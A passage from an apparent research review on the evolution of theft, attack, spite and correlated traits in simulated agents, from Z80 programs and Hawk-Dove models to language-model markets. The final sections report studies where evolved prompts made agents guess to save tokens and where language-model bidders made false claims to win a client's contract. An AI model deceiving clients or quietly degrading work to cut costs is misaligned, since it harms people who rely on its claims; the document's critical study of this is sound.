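When every program received the same income, stealing was rare whether programs met random partners or neighbours. Programs that met only neighbours evolved more structured code and resembled each other more closely. Jha and colleagues suggest that meeting similar programs, a form of assortment, allowed more intricate copying code to evolve.

Location mattered more when income varied across the grid. When programs interacted with random partners, the population kept simple copiers and had little energy. When programs interacted only with neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones, and the population ended with significantly more energy.

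In another experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. They received free energy only when their balance fell below a threshold, such as a quarter of the maximum. Each program could add a fixed number to its input (the solo task) or add its partner's input to its own (the joint task). Each received 120 units of energy if both solved the solo task, and 144 if both solved the joint task. If they solved different tasks, the solo solver received 168 and the joint solver 48.

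A program therefore earned more from the solo task whatever its partner did, but at the threshold of a quarter, the population still came to favour the joint task. Stealing rose while the joint task was spreading, then fell. Programs that met only neighbours solved the joint task more often. Cooperation depended on access to the partner's input, and far fewer programs solved the joint task when they had to evolve their own way of communicating that input.

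### How the order of copying changes the winner

To isolate a possible cause, Jha and colleagues built a much simpler model with 1,000 agents. Each agent either always cooperates or always steals, and it meets random partners. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two thieves lose 0.5 each. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In every encounter, one agent's type replaces the other's, and each agent's chance of replacing the other's type equals its share of the pair's energy.

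The researchers changed only the order of three events: interacting, deciding who copies, and copying. Suppose a cooperator and a thief each have 10 units.

1. *Interact, decide, copy.* The interaction leaves the cooperator with 8 units and the thief with 13.5. The thief then has a 63% chance of being the one that copies.
2. *Decide, interact, copy.* Each has a 50% chance, because the decision comes before the theft. If the cooperator wins, its copy takes the thief's place and the 13.5 units there.
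3. *Decide, copy, interact.* Each again has a 50% chance, but the pair becomes two cooperators or two thieves before any theft happens. Two cooperators end with 12 units each and two thieves with 9.5.

Thieves took over under the first order, and cooperators took over under the other two. Under the first, a thief can immediately use stolen energy to win the contest over copying. Under the second, stolen energy goes to whichever type wins the place, so it gives thieves no immediate advantage. Cooperators still gain from meeting each other, while thieves lose from meeting each other, so places held by cooperators tend to become richer and win later contests. Under the third, a thief can rob only its own copy.

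The third order also creates complete assortment. Agents meet at random, but by the time they interact, both are always of the same type, so their relatedness in Hamilton's rule is 1 at that point.

Jha and colleagues next let agents inherit one of the three orders along with their type. In each encounter, the agents' energy shares determined whose order applied. Cooperators took over when two thieves who met lost energy or broke even. When each thief gained 1 unit, thieves and cooperators both persisted, and cooperators kept a substantial share.

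This model shows that the order of events can decide the outcome. It is less clear that this explains the results with Z80 programs, in which interacting and copying overlap. A successful theft there immediately raises the thief's chance of running its next copying instruction, which resembles the first order, in which thieves won. Programs can evolve to copy earlier or to disable a partner before it steals, but the simple model does not show how much such changes contributed. Jha and colleagues leave open what would lead programs to evolve the first order instead.

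### What counts as cooperation

Stealing did spread in another version of the Z80 world, where programs with more than 128 units received no free energy and the program with more energy in each pair always ran first. This version also added an instruction for transferring energy to another program without loss. A program above the limit could gain energy by stealing, or by giving energy to a partner, collecting free energy and later getting back what it gave.

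When each program used its own energy to run instructions on its processor, and each theft or gift moved 16 units, stealing became common in a large part of the population. When the energy came from the program whose memory the instruction accessed, giving became common. In both cases, programs met only their neighbours. The amount of theft therefore depends on which programs receive free energy and which supply the energy for computing, even where neighbours are often relatives.

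The second billing rule also allowed programs to exploit others without STEAL. With that instruction switched off, some programs evolved to run copying code in their partner's memory, so that the partner was charged for it. Jha and colleagues call this strategy mutualistic because the programs depended on each other, but it also let one program reproduce using another's resources. Counting STEAL instructions would not have revealed this.

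Jha and colleagues call programs that do not steal "cooperative", though they acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners. They argue that energy left with a partner remains available for the partner's future computation. But when copying succeeds, that partner no longer exists, and the energy goes to the new copy.

Suppose a program is certain to overwrite a partner that has 24 units of energy. If it does not steal, its copy inherits all 24. If it first steals 16, it receives 12.8 and its copy inherits the remaining 8, for a total of 20.8. Stealing therefore leaves the program and its copy with 3.2 fewer units, and running the instruction uses 1 more. Stealing can still be worthwhile if the extra energy helps the program copy itself before its partner does, or if the copying fails. But a program that is likely to win can do better by overwriting its partner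 without stealing first.

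## Attacking rivals, with and without a direct gain

An agent that attacks a rival can gain by taking what the victim was carrying and by having fewer or weaker competitors. The Z80 programs that overwrote their partners gained in both ways, because they took over the partner's energy as well as its place in the population. Either gain can also occur without the other. Taking a victim's resources is worthwhile if the victim carries more than the attacker is likely to lose in the attack, however many other agents there are. An attack that takes nothing lowers the attacker's own resource balance, so it can spread only if it lowers the average fitness of the attacker's rivals by more.

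### Fighting over food

The standard model of plunder is the *Hawk-Dove game*, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Two agents meet at a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares it with another Dove but retreats from a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. The average payoffs are:

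| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

If a fraction p of a well-mixed population are Hawks, the average Hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and the average Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The difference is (V − pC)/2. If C is greater than V, Hawks do better when they make up less than V/C of the population and worse when they make up more, so their share settles at V/C. If C is less than V, Hawks do better at any share and take over. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) gives a general formula for two-action games that leads to the same result.

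Suppose the food is worth 10 units and an injury loses an agent 40. A quarter of the population will be Hawks, and the average agent will gain 3.75 units per meeting, compared with 5 if everyone were a Dove. If an injury loses an agent only 20, half will be Hawks and the average gain falls to 2.5. Milder injuries can therefore leave everyone worse off, because they lead to more fights.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that contests between equals are likely to lead to a mix of behaviours, either because individuals differ from one another or because each individual varies its own behaviour. But they thought that most real contests are unequal, for example because one side is larger or has more to gain. An agent that can strike a rival from behind risks very little, so it may benefit from attacking even where an open fight would be too dangerous.

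### Attacks among evolved networks

Agents in the simulated oceans of Bejjani and colleagues could attack others from behind. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square of cells directly in front of the attacker, leaving the victims' resources for the attacker or others to eat.

The researchers compared blind agents with sighted ones, which could see a patch of seven by seven cells around them. Both had a compass and could sense the resources in their own cell. There were four runs of each type at each world size, and the averages were:

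| World (cells) | Agents | Sighted: population | Sighted: attacks as share of actions | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: population | Blind: attacks as share of actions | Blind: kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 at start | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 at start | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 at start | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
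| 128 × 128 | 512 at start | 1,092 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 869 | 1.1% | 0.86 |

The last row leaves out a blind population that died out.

Sighted agents attacked rarely and killed about 0.75 agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues call this a successful kill rate of about 75%, but one attack can kill several agents, so the share of attacks that killed anyone may have been lower. Two of the blind populations averaged more than one kill per attack. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack needs no aim. Such clusters almost never formed among sighted agents, which may have evolved to avoid each other.

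The sighted agents' attack figures hardly changed between the smallest world and one with 64 times the area, but the blind agents' figures changed a great deal. As a result, sight gave a clear advantage in accuracy only in the two larger worlds. Results were also more consistent from run to run in larger worlds. Walsman told John that a larger population is less likely to "get wiped out by something pathological early on".

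Sighted agents aimed better than blind ones but still killed each other often. Multiplying attacks by kills per attack suggests that, in the world of 512 by 512 cells, about one sighted agent in 90 died in an attack at each step, compared with one blind agent in 60. Relative to their numbers, sighted agents made two-thirds fewer attacks but killed only about a third fewer agents. Their populations were more than twice as large, probably because they were better at finding food. They spent 53% of their actions eating and 26% moving, while blind agents spent 40% eating and 42% moving.

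Agents with a view of only three by three cells behaved much like blind agents, while a view of nine by nine cells was no better than seven by seven. Bejjani and colleagues point out that these agents have no memory, so distant objects seldom affect the best immediate action.

### Weaker attacks

In the main experiments, an attack did 10 points of damage, and no agent had more than 10 points of health. Bejjani and colleagues also tried attacks that did 5 or 2.5 points, using sighted agents in the 256-by-256-cell world. A 5-point attack could still kill a newborn, which starts with 5 points of health, but not a healthy adult.

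When attacks did half as much damage, agents attacked much less often and killed fewer agents per attack. Their populations grew larger, and they spent more time moving and eating. Reducing the damage to a quarter had little further effect. The researchers argue that attacking becomes less useful when a kill takes several attacks, so selection favours it less and agents do not become as good at it.

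The larger populations are weak evidence for this, since weaker attacks would kill fewer agents even if nobody changed their behaviour. The fall in the number of attacks is better evidence, because agents could still attack as often as before. Milder injuries instead lead to more fighting in the Hawk-Dove game, where a Hawk wins food as soon as its rival retreats. In the simulated ocean, however, the attacker gets nothing to eat until its victim dies, so weakening the attack reduces the gain as well as the danger.

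In another trial, newborns started with 1 point of health instead of 5, and all agents healed more slowly. Agents attacked less often, which Bejjani and colleagues attribute to the young having to concentrate on foraging. Having more fragile victims did not help attackers, because a full-strength attack already killed every agent it hit.

Bejjani and colleagues call these attacks predation, but a kill also removes a competitor for the food nearby. As John describes it, the winner gets all the contested resources in a grid square. The experiments do not show how much each gain contributed. A further experiment could test this by moving every victim's resources to a distant cell. If agents still evolved to attack, taking those resources could not be the whole explanation.

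### When harm alone is enough

Suppose an attack yields nothing to eat. In a population with a fixed size of N, one agent gives up c units of fitness to make one rival lose d. The other N − 1 agents lose d between them, or d/(N − 1) on average. The attacker's relative fitness therefore rises if

c < d/(N − 1)

Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's fitness by c = 1 and its rivals' combined fitness by d = 6. In a population of five, the rivals lose 1.5 on average, which is more than the attacker loses, so the attacker's relative fitness rises. In a population of 50, they lose only 0.12 on average, so it falls. If every agent starts with a fitness of 10, the attacker's share of the total rises from 20% to 20.9% in the small population and falls from 2% to 1.8% in the large one. With these values, selection favours the attack only in populations of six or fewer.

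Population size no longer matters if the attack lowers every rival's fitness by d, as when an agent poisons a shared food supply and is itself immune. The average rival then loses d, so the condition is c < d. In the population of 50, the attacker would have a fitness of 9 and everyone else 4, and its share would rise from 2% to 4.4%.

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no mutant can do better in a population where everyone else uses it. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended this idea to finite populations and contests among any number of individuals. In an infinite population, a single mutant cannot affect the average payoff of the others, so it can spread only by raising its own payoff. In a finite population, it can also spread by lowering theirs. A strategy that brings each agent the highest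 payoff may therefore be unstable.

Hamilton explained spite in 1970 by pointing out that relatedness can be negative. An agent does not attack itself, so attackers are slightly less likely than others to be attacked. If two of five agents are attackers, each attacker has one other attacker among its four possible opponents, while each peaceful agent has two. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is the difference between these fractions, 1/4 − 2/4 = −1/4, or −1/(N − 1) in a population of N agents. Attacking changes the victim's fitness by −d. Multiplying this by the relatedness gives d/(N − 1), which must exceed the attacker's own fitness loss, c, for selection to favour attacking. This condition is the same for any number of attackers.

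Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that harming rivals at random in this way is selfish rather than spiteful. They count surviving offspring, and by that measure the attacker gains. If the five agents in the example compete for five places in the next generation, the attacker can expect to fill 1.05 of them instead of 1. In their terms, a spiteful agent ends up with fewer surviving offspring, and such behaviour can evolve only if agents direct the harm at those less closely related to them than the agents that benefit. Measured by the resource balance, the attack is still spite because the attacker has less energy afterwards, but both ways of counting predict the same behaviour.

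An agent can also harm its rivals by taking more than it needs. Patel and colleagues reanalysed a model in which animals hold oversized territories. If each unit of territory reduces the owner's fecundity by a, the stable territory size in a population of N animals is 1/(aN), so halving the population doubles it. The result does not depend on how far offspring move. When offspring stay close, neighbours are more closely related, which discourages harm, but they also compete more with each other, which encourages it. These two effects cancel out. An agent that buys up computing time it cannot use might benefit in the same way.

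### Local competition

Selection can favour spite even in a population of thousands if its members compete in small groups. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, showed that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had thought, and that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that competition between social partners lowers their effective relatedness, which can then become negative. For the same reason, local competition works against altruism.

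An equation by the mathematician Christian Hilbe, which Karev reproduces, makes this precise. Suppose an infinite population interacts and reproduces in random groups of N. Hilbe showed that the ordinary replicator equation still applies if one replaces each payoff g_ij, which type i earns from meeting type j, with

g_ij − (g_ij + g_ji)/N

An attacker that meets a peaceful agent loses c, and the peaceful agent loses d. The attacker's adjusted payoff is therefore −c + (c + d)/N, which is positive if c < d/(N − 1). N is the number of agents that compete with each other, so a million agents competing in groups of five are under the same selection for spite as a population of five.

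Competition may also be only partly local. Suppose a fraction a of it takes place within groups of N and the rest across a very large population. If an attacker loses c and does harm d, both small, spite spreads when approximately c < ad/(N − a). In groups of five, with harm six times the attacker's loss, more than 71% of competition must be local for spite to spread.

There is evidence for this effect in living organisms. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) found that selection favoured spiteful strains of this bacterium more when competition was local than when it was global. Male fig wasps, which compete for females inside a fig, fight much more intensely when there are fewer males. Patel and colleagues note that this fits their prediction, though they would call the fighting selfish unless the males can recognise their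 relatives.

Spite is less useful when a population can spread into empty space. Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, grew yeast that made a sugar-digesting enzyme together with yeast that didn't make it but could use the digested sugar. In shaken liquid, the producers became rarer. In colonies spreading over a solid surface, they first declined but then increased. The edge of each colony had separated into sectors that each contained only one type, and the producers' sectors advanced faster.

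Agents that weaken their own neighbours should spread more slowly for the same reason, although Van Dyken and colleagues did not test spite. An exception is a population that expands along a single line. It has no neighbouring sectors competing for the same space, so a type that reaches the front by chance can stay ahead even if it is harmful. The researchers calculated that even spite against relatives could spread this way.

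### Caps, tournaments and payoff differences

Someone who runs a population of agents can accidentally create these conditions by capping its size, because one agent's loss can then free a place for another's offspring. A cap has no such effect while the population is well below it. With a single cap of 1,000, harming one rival is worthwhile only if the rival loses more than 999 times as much as the attacker. If each server has its own cap of five agents and fills vacancies only with the offspring of its own agents, the rival needs to lose only more than four times as much.

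Tournaments can reward spite even in larger groups. Pilgrim and colleagues copied only the five most profitable of their 20 agents. Suppose agents in such a market could sabotage each other, and the agent in sixth place has 98 units while the one in fifth has 100. If the sixth agent gives up 1 unit to make the fifth lose 6, it moves into fifth place, with 97 units against 94, and is copied. Its 19 rivals lose only 0.32 units each on average, less than the 1 unit it gave up, but it needed to overtake only one of them.

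Selection can also depend on who wins each encounter. The economist John Morgan and the computer scientist Kenneth Steiglitz studied this case in 2003 with a modified replicator equation, which Karev gives as

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j (g_ij − g_ji)x_j

Here, a type's growth depends on how much more it earns than its opponents. Attackers spread whenever c < d, the same condition as in a population of two. For intermediate cases, Morgan and Steiglitz multiplied the opponent's payoff by a number β between 0 and 1, which they called the degree of spite. Attackers then spread if β is greater than c/d, which is one-sixth in the running example.

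Karev let populations with different levels of spite, β, compete, and selection favoured no spite in one game and the maximum in another. When everyone takes the same action and earns P, the growth rate is P(1 − β), so a higher β slows growth if P is positive and slows decline if P is negative. Adding the same amount to every payoff can therefore reverse the result. This makes the result hard to apply unless a payoff of zero has a clear meaning, such as income just covering upkeep.

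Selection on relative payoffs can also lead agents to waste resources without attacking anyone. Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both maximise their own expected payoff, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If one raises its spending to 50, its expected profit falls to about 17, but its rival's falls further, to about 8. Selection on relative payoffs favours such increases until both spend 50 and neither expects any profit. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that, when entering a contest is costly, evolutionary stability in a finite population leads players to enter more often and try harder than self-interest would. Their total spending can exceed the value of the prize.

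Konrad and Morath (2015) found a similar effect on decisions to go to war. In small groups, evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested players would accept. Suppose two equally strong agents can divide 100 units or fight over them, which destroys 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so a self-interested agent accepts any share above 40. In a population of N, selection on relative payoffs favours rejecting any share below 40 + 20/N, which is 42 in a population of ten and 50 in a population of two.

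### What limits spite

An attacker shares the benefit of its attack with every surviving rival. In the population of five, the attacker ends with a fitness of 9, while the three bystanders keep their 10. Each bystander's share of the total rises from 20% to 23.3%, more than the attacker's. An agent would therefore do best if another agent attacked a third. Spite can still spread because the victim's loss lowers the average for peaceful agents, but in a large population the bystanders receive almost all the benefit.

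Attackers may also hit their own copies. *Bacteriocins* are toxins that kill competing strains, though making them reduces a bacterium's own fitness. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains why models predict most toxin production at intermediate relatedness. If few neighbours are relatives, little of the benefit goes to the producer's own strain, and if almost all are, there are few competitors to kill. In an experiment by Inglis and colleagues, spiteful strains likewise did better at intermediate than at high relatedness.

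Agents that can recognise their copies can avoid attacking them. Suppose k attackers in a population of N attack only peaceful agents. Each attacker loses c and inflicts a total loss of d, so the average peaceful agent loses dk/(N − k). With c = 1 and d = 6, the attackers' share grows once it exceeds a seventh of the population, however large the population is. They must first reach that share, by drift or by living close together. Agents in the world of Bejjani and colleagues inherit a colour that others can see. This colour could in theory serve for recognition, but the researchers did not test whether agents used it that way.

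Retaliation can remove the advantage. In the population of five, an attacker loses 1 and its rivals lose 1.5 on average, so it gains only 0.5 relative to them. Suppose the victim can retaliate on the same terms, losing 1 to make the attacker lose 6. If it does so more than about 9% of the time, the original attack no longer raises the attacker's relative fitness. Selection can favour retaliation too, since it meets the same condition as the first attack. In the simulated oceans, however, a full-strength attack left no survivors to retaliate.

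If spite takes over, it can destroy the population. When all five agents attack at random, each loses an average of 7 of its 10 units and may have too little left to survive. An agent that stopped attacking would save 1 unit, but each of its rivals would lose 1.5 fewer units on average, so the agent would fall behind. Patel and colleagues note that very small populations tend to die out even without spite, so researchers are unlikely to observe many cases of spite in them.

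### Spite and fair offers

Punishment, too, means giving up resources to reduce another agent's. The fines in the model by Anagnou and colleagues took ten times as much from the offender as from the punisher. In a fixed population of ten or fewer, imposing such a fine would raise the punisher's relative fitness even if it did nothing to protect the food supply. Spite can therefore help maintain behaviour that benefits others.

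Researchers often study this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 5% gives up that 5% to deprive the proposer of the other 95%. By the condition for spite, this raises the responder's relative fitness in populations of up to 19 agents.

*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) began with a selfish and a fair strategy competing in a finite population, then added five others one at a time. Spite promoted fairness, while altruism inhibited it. This can happen in a simple version of the game where players take both roles in turn and offer either 0.5 or 0.1. Fair players offer 0.5 and accept nothing less, while unfair players offer 0.1 and accept anything. Spiteful players offer 0.1 but demand 0.5, and altruistic players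 offer 0.5 but accept 0.1.

| Partner | Fair player earns | Unfair player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unfair | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spiteful | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Altruistic | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Spiteful players reject low offers, which lowers unfair players' earnings more than fair players'. Altruistic players accept low offers and so reward unfairness. In the 2017 study, larger populations contained less spite and more altruism, as expected from the condition for spite, but fairness remained dominant.

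*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) adds prejudice to the same four strategies. Some players are prejudiced and can recognise each other. When they meet, they raise low offers and reduce high demands by an amount e, and they do the reverse with everyone else. When e passed half the difference between the high and low offers (0.2 in this example), the share of spiteful players in large populations jumped from almost zero to about half.

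At that point, prejudiced spiteful players begin to accept each other's offers. If e is 0.25, they offer each other 0.35 and demand only 0.25. In large populations under strong selection, almost every player became prejudiced, so most spiteful players must have been trading successfully. Prejudiced players with unfair strategies then earn just as much as they do, which may explain why the spiteful share stopped at about half. The model shows that strategies that are spiteful to outsiders can spread if they allow cooperation within the group. Patra and colleagues cite earlier work in which spite maintained fairness when players met their own type less often than by chance, but their model does not show this.

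*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) connects spite and fairness through the state of a shared resource. The proposer owns a resource that regrows, and the responder helps to harvest it for a share. The proposer offers either 50% or 5% of each harvest, and both players can base each move on the other's last move and on whether the resource is plentiful or depleted. An agreement uses up some of the resource, while a failure to agree gives it time to recover.

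Fairness was common and spite was rare when the resource regrew quickly. If it regrew slowly, it recovered only when players failed to agree. In large populations where the same players were likely to meet many times, players then often evolved to make low offers and high demands while the resource was depleted, and their failed negotiations let it recover. Once it was plentiful, many pairs agreed on equal shares, which depleted it again. In small populations, drift largely hid this pattern.

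The refusals in this model can benefit both players. Suppose they share each harvest equally, and a depleted resource yields a fraction n of a full harvest. If they always agree, each earns 0.5n per round after the first harvest. If they refuse whenever the resource is depleted, each earns 0.5 every second round, or 0.25 on average, which is better if n is less than a half. In that case, a refusal that looks like spite in a single round increases what both players earn over time. But if upkeep draws down an agent's balance, it can refuse only while that balance lasts, so a poor agent may have to accept an offer that a richer one could reject.

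## Traits that spread although nobody pays for them

Overuse, theft, attack and spite spread when they raise an agent's own fitness or lower its rivals'. A behaviour that doesn't affect fitness can also spread if it shares a cause with one that does. Such behaviours are called *correlated traits*. Suppose every word an agent writes uses up some of its resources, and agents that write less make more mistakes. Selection for short answers will then make mistakes more common, even though mistakes don't gain an agent any resources.

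### How selection on one trait changes another

Field biologists used to estimate selection one trait at a time, as Svensson explains in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023). The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold changed this with *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), which showed how to measure selection on several traits together. The equation at the centre of their approach is

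Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists how much the population's average for each trait changes in one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how much relative fitness changes when one trait increases and all the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and, for each pair of traits, the covariance, which measures how far heritable differences in one go together with heritable differences in the other. For two traits, the equation becomes

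Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose the first trait is the number of *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and produce) an agent writes, and the second is its accuracy. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, each variance is 1 and the covariance equals the correlation, say 0.8. A market that charges for tokens but doesn't reward accuracy might have β₁ = −0.5 and β₂ = 0. Token use then falls by 0.5 standard deviations, and accuracy by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

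Buyers could keep accuracy from falling by paying for it. This would require β₂ = 0.4, and token use would then fall by only 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18. If the correlation were 1, keeping accuracy level would stop token use from falling at all.

A trait can even change in the opposite direction to the selection acting on it. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a population of Darwin's finches in which only 15% of 634 birds survived from 1976 to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds with deeper and, if anything, shorter bills. But heavy birds with deep bills also tend to have long bills, and the next generation's bills were about 3% longer.

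The survivors' traits can be a poor guide to what helped them survive. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives the example of bugs that Arnold collected after a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the dead, although a larger thorax improved a bug's chances of survival if its other measurements stayed the same. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, which greatly reduced their chances.

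Holsinger warns that predictions over many generations assume that G stays constant. That assumption is doubtful for language-model agents, since a single new instruction in a prompt could make an agent both brief and accurate. Svensson adds that a correlation between traits may slow a population's progress towards the best combination without stopping it. But this requires selection on both traits, so selection will not restore accuracy if accuracy has no effect on fitness.

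### A market that charges for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues tested this in a second version of their simulated market. Agents again started with 1,000 units and received 100 for every answer, but they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote and nothing for errors. The rules for bankruptcy and copying were the same as in the market with fines. The researchers ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time. They also ran ten comparison populations without payments or balances, where each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with copies of randomly chosen agents.

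In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them in its answer. The averages were:

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
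| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final population from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Charging for tokens roughly halved their use, and accuracy fell sharply. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 under random removal, so the markets had not created it. Language models calculate better when they write out their steps, and the prompts affected how much they wrote.

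Where errors led to fines, the evolved prompts included "work through each problem step by step" and "double-check your calculations". Prompts that evolved where tokens were expensive instead included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory".

An agent with average starting traits would lose about 215 units a round in the market that fined errors and 209 in the market that charged for tokens, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round in either one. By the end, the average agent was gaining 70 units a round in the market with fines but still losing 60 in the token market, which helps explain why bankruptcies were more frequent there.

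The token market also lost most of its diversity. In eight of ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened under random removal. The two populations replaced agents at almost the same rate, so the number of replacements cannot explain the difference. If such a market later began to fine agents for errors, selection would have few lineages to choose from and would depend more on new mutations.

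### What the random population rules out

The rise in accuracy under random removal may come from a bias in how the prompts mutated. Another instance of the same model rewrote each parent's prompt "with variation" and may have tended to add instructions about careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes on cooperation among language models could not separate the effects of such a bias from those of selection.

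The randomly replaced population is a *neutral control*, meaning it has mutation and inheritance but no selection. It also controls for question difficulty, because the control populations received the same questions as the markets. All agents in a run faced the same question each round, so without this control, a rise between the first and last rounds could have come from an easier final question.

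The rises in the control were not statistically significant, but ten runs may be too few to detect a moderate bias. The control still makes the token market's result more convincing, because accuracy fell in that market but tended to rise without selection. The final gap between the two was 57 percentage points, about twice the fall within the token market.

The control for the market with fines had nearly three times as many replacements as the market itself, so mutation bias had more opportunities to build up. The 27-point gap in final accuracy may therefore understate the effect of selection. Token use was also higher in this market than in the control (443 compared with 383), but not significantly. Only the token market provides clear evidence that selection on one trait changed another.

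Some mutation bias is still possible there. The model may have exaggerated the instructions in each prompt, making terse prompts terser and careful ones more careful. Selection would still have determined which kind of prompt became common, but mutation could have sped up the change. The control cannot measure this well because it contained few extremely terse prompts. Another test could take prompts from the end of each market and let them mutate for several generations without selection.

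### Worse answers without scheming

In AI safety, *scheming* means that a model pursues a goal of its own and hides this from the people overseeing it. A scheming agent in the token market might have realised that nobody checked its answers and saved money by guessing. But these agents, like those in the market with fines, didn't know the payment rule and had no feedback or memory, so they could not work out which answers were profitable.

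The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either, since it received only a prompt and an instruction to vary it. Prompts that discouraged working led to smaller bills, and agents with smaller bills left more copies. To find the cause, an inspector would have had to look at the payment rule and at which prompts the market copied. A search for secret plans would have found nothing, because the agents that guessed were doing as their prompts told them.

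It is uncertain how widely the result applies. The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers chose the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds after a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or compete for customers. An agent with a calculator could have been both brief and accurate, so the correlation depends on the available tools as well as the model.

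The market's most artificial feature is that it paid in full for every answer, right or wrong. A customer who found that nine answers in ten were wrong would probably stop buying. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that weak agents are less likely to succeed where buyers verify the work, but point out that in some fields buyers can't or don't verify it. They also expect other correlations to be harder to anticipate, citing as an example the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated tasks.

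### Competing for a client

Buyers can also reward sellers for their claims about their work. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated contests in which two language-model agents bid for a client's contract. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say about themselves.

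After a session, an agent learned whether it had won, read the client's feedback and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. There were no births, deaths or resource balances, so the experiment shows what an agent learns from competition but does not show what would spread through a population. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they did not test whether honest agents could spread among deceptive ones.

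The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the average results were:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Deception was therefore already common, and revision made it somewhat more common. The rise in bids won is hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but the reported starting rates add up to less than 15% for every model. If two equal bidders had each won half the time, a later rate of 37% would not be an improvement. The starting figures also come from contests in which each bidder made only one statement, so the share of turns with a false claim should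 equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but the table gives 48% for turns and 88% for sessions.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, some agents were advised to win honestly as they revised their instructions. These agents could still win, and Gemini won every contest. They made false claims in fewer turns, but Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without the advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honesty requires more elaborate rhetoric. But their measure counts false claims, so these agents were not winning by honesty alone.

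The researchers also tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22%. Deception transferred better in this small test, but the supposedly honest strategy still won far more often than unrevised instructions did.

Unlike the arithmetic agents, the bidders pursued their goal deliberately. Gemini, for example, explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns after revising its instructions without advice on honesty. The client was told to consider whether a bidder had "explicitly promised" to meet the requirements, and a bidder that could not meet them could make that promise only by lying. Lying was therefore more than a side effect of some other trait, and in Lande and Arnold's equation it probably had a positive β of its own.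 No bidder had to carry out the contract, so a false promise had no consequences.

### Competing for an audience

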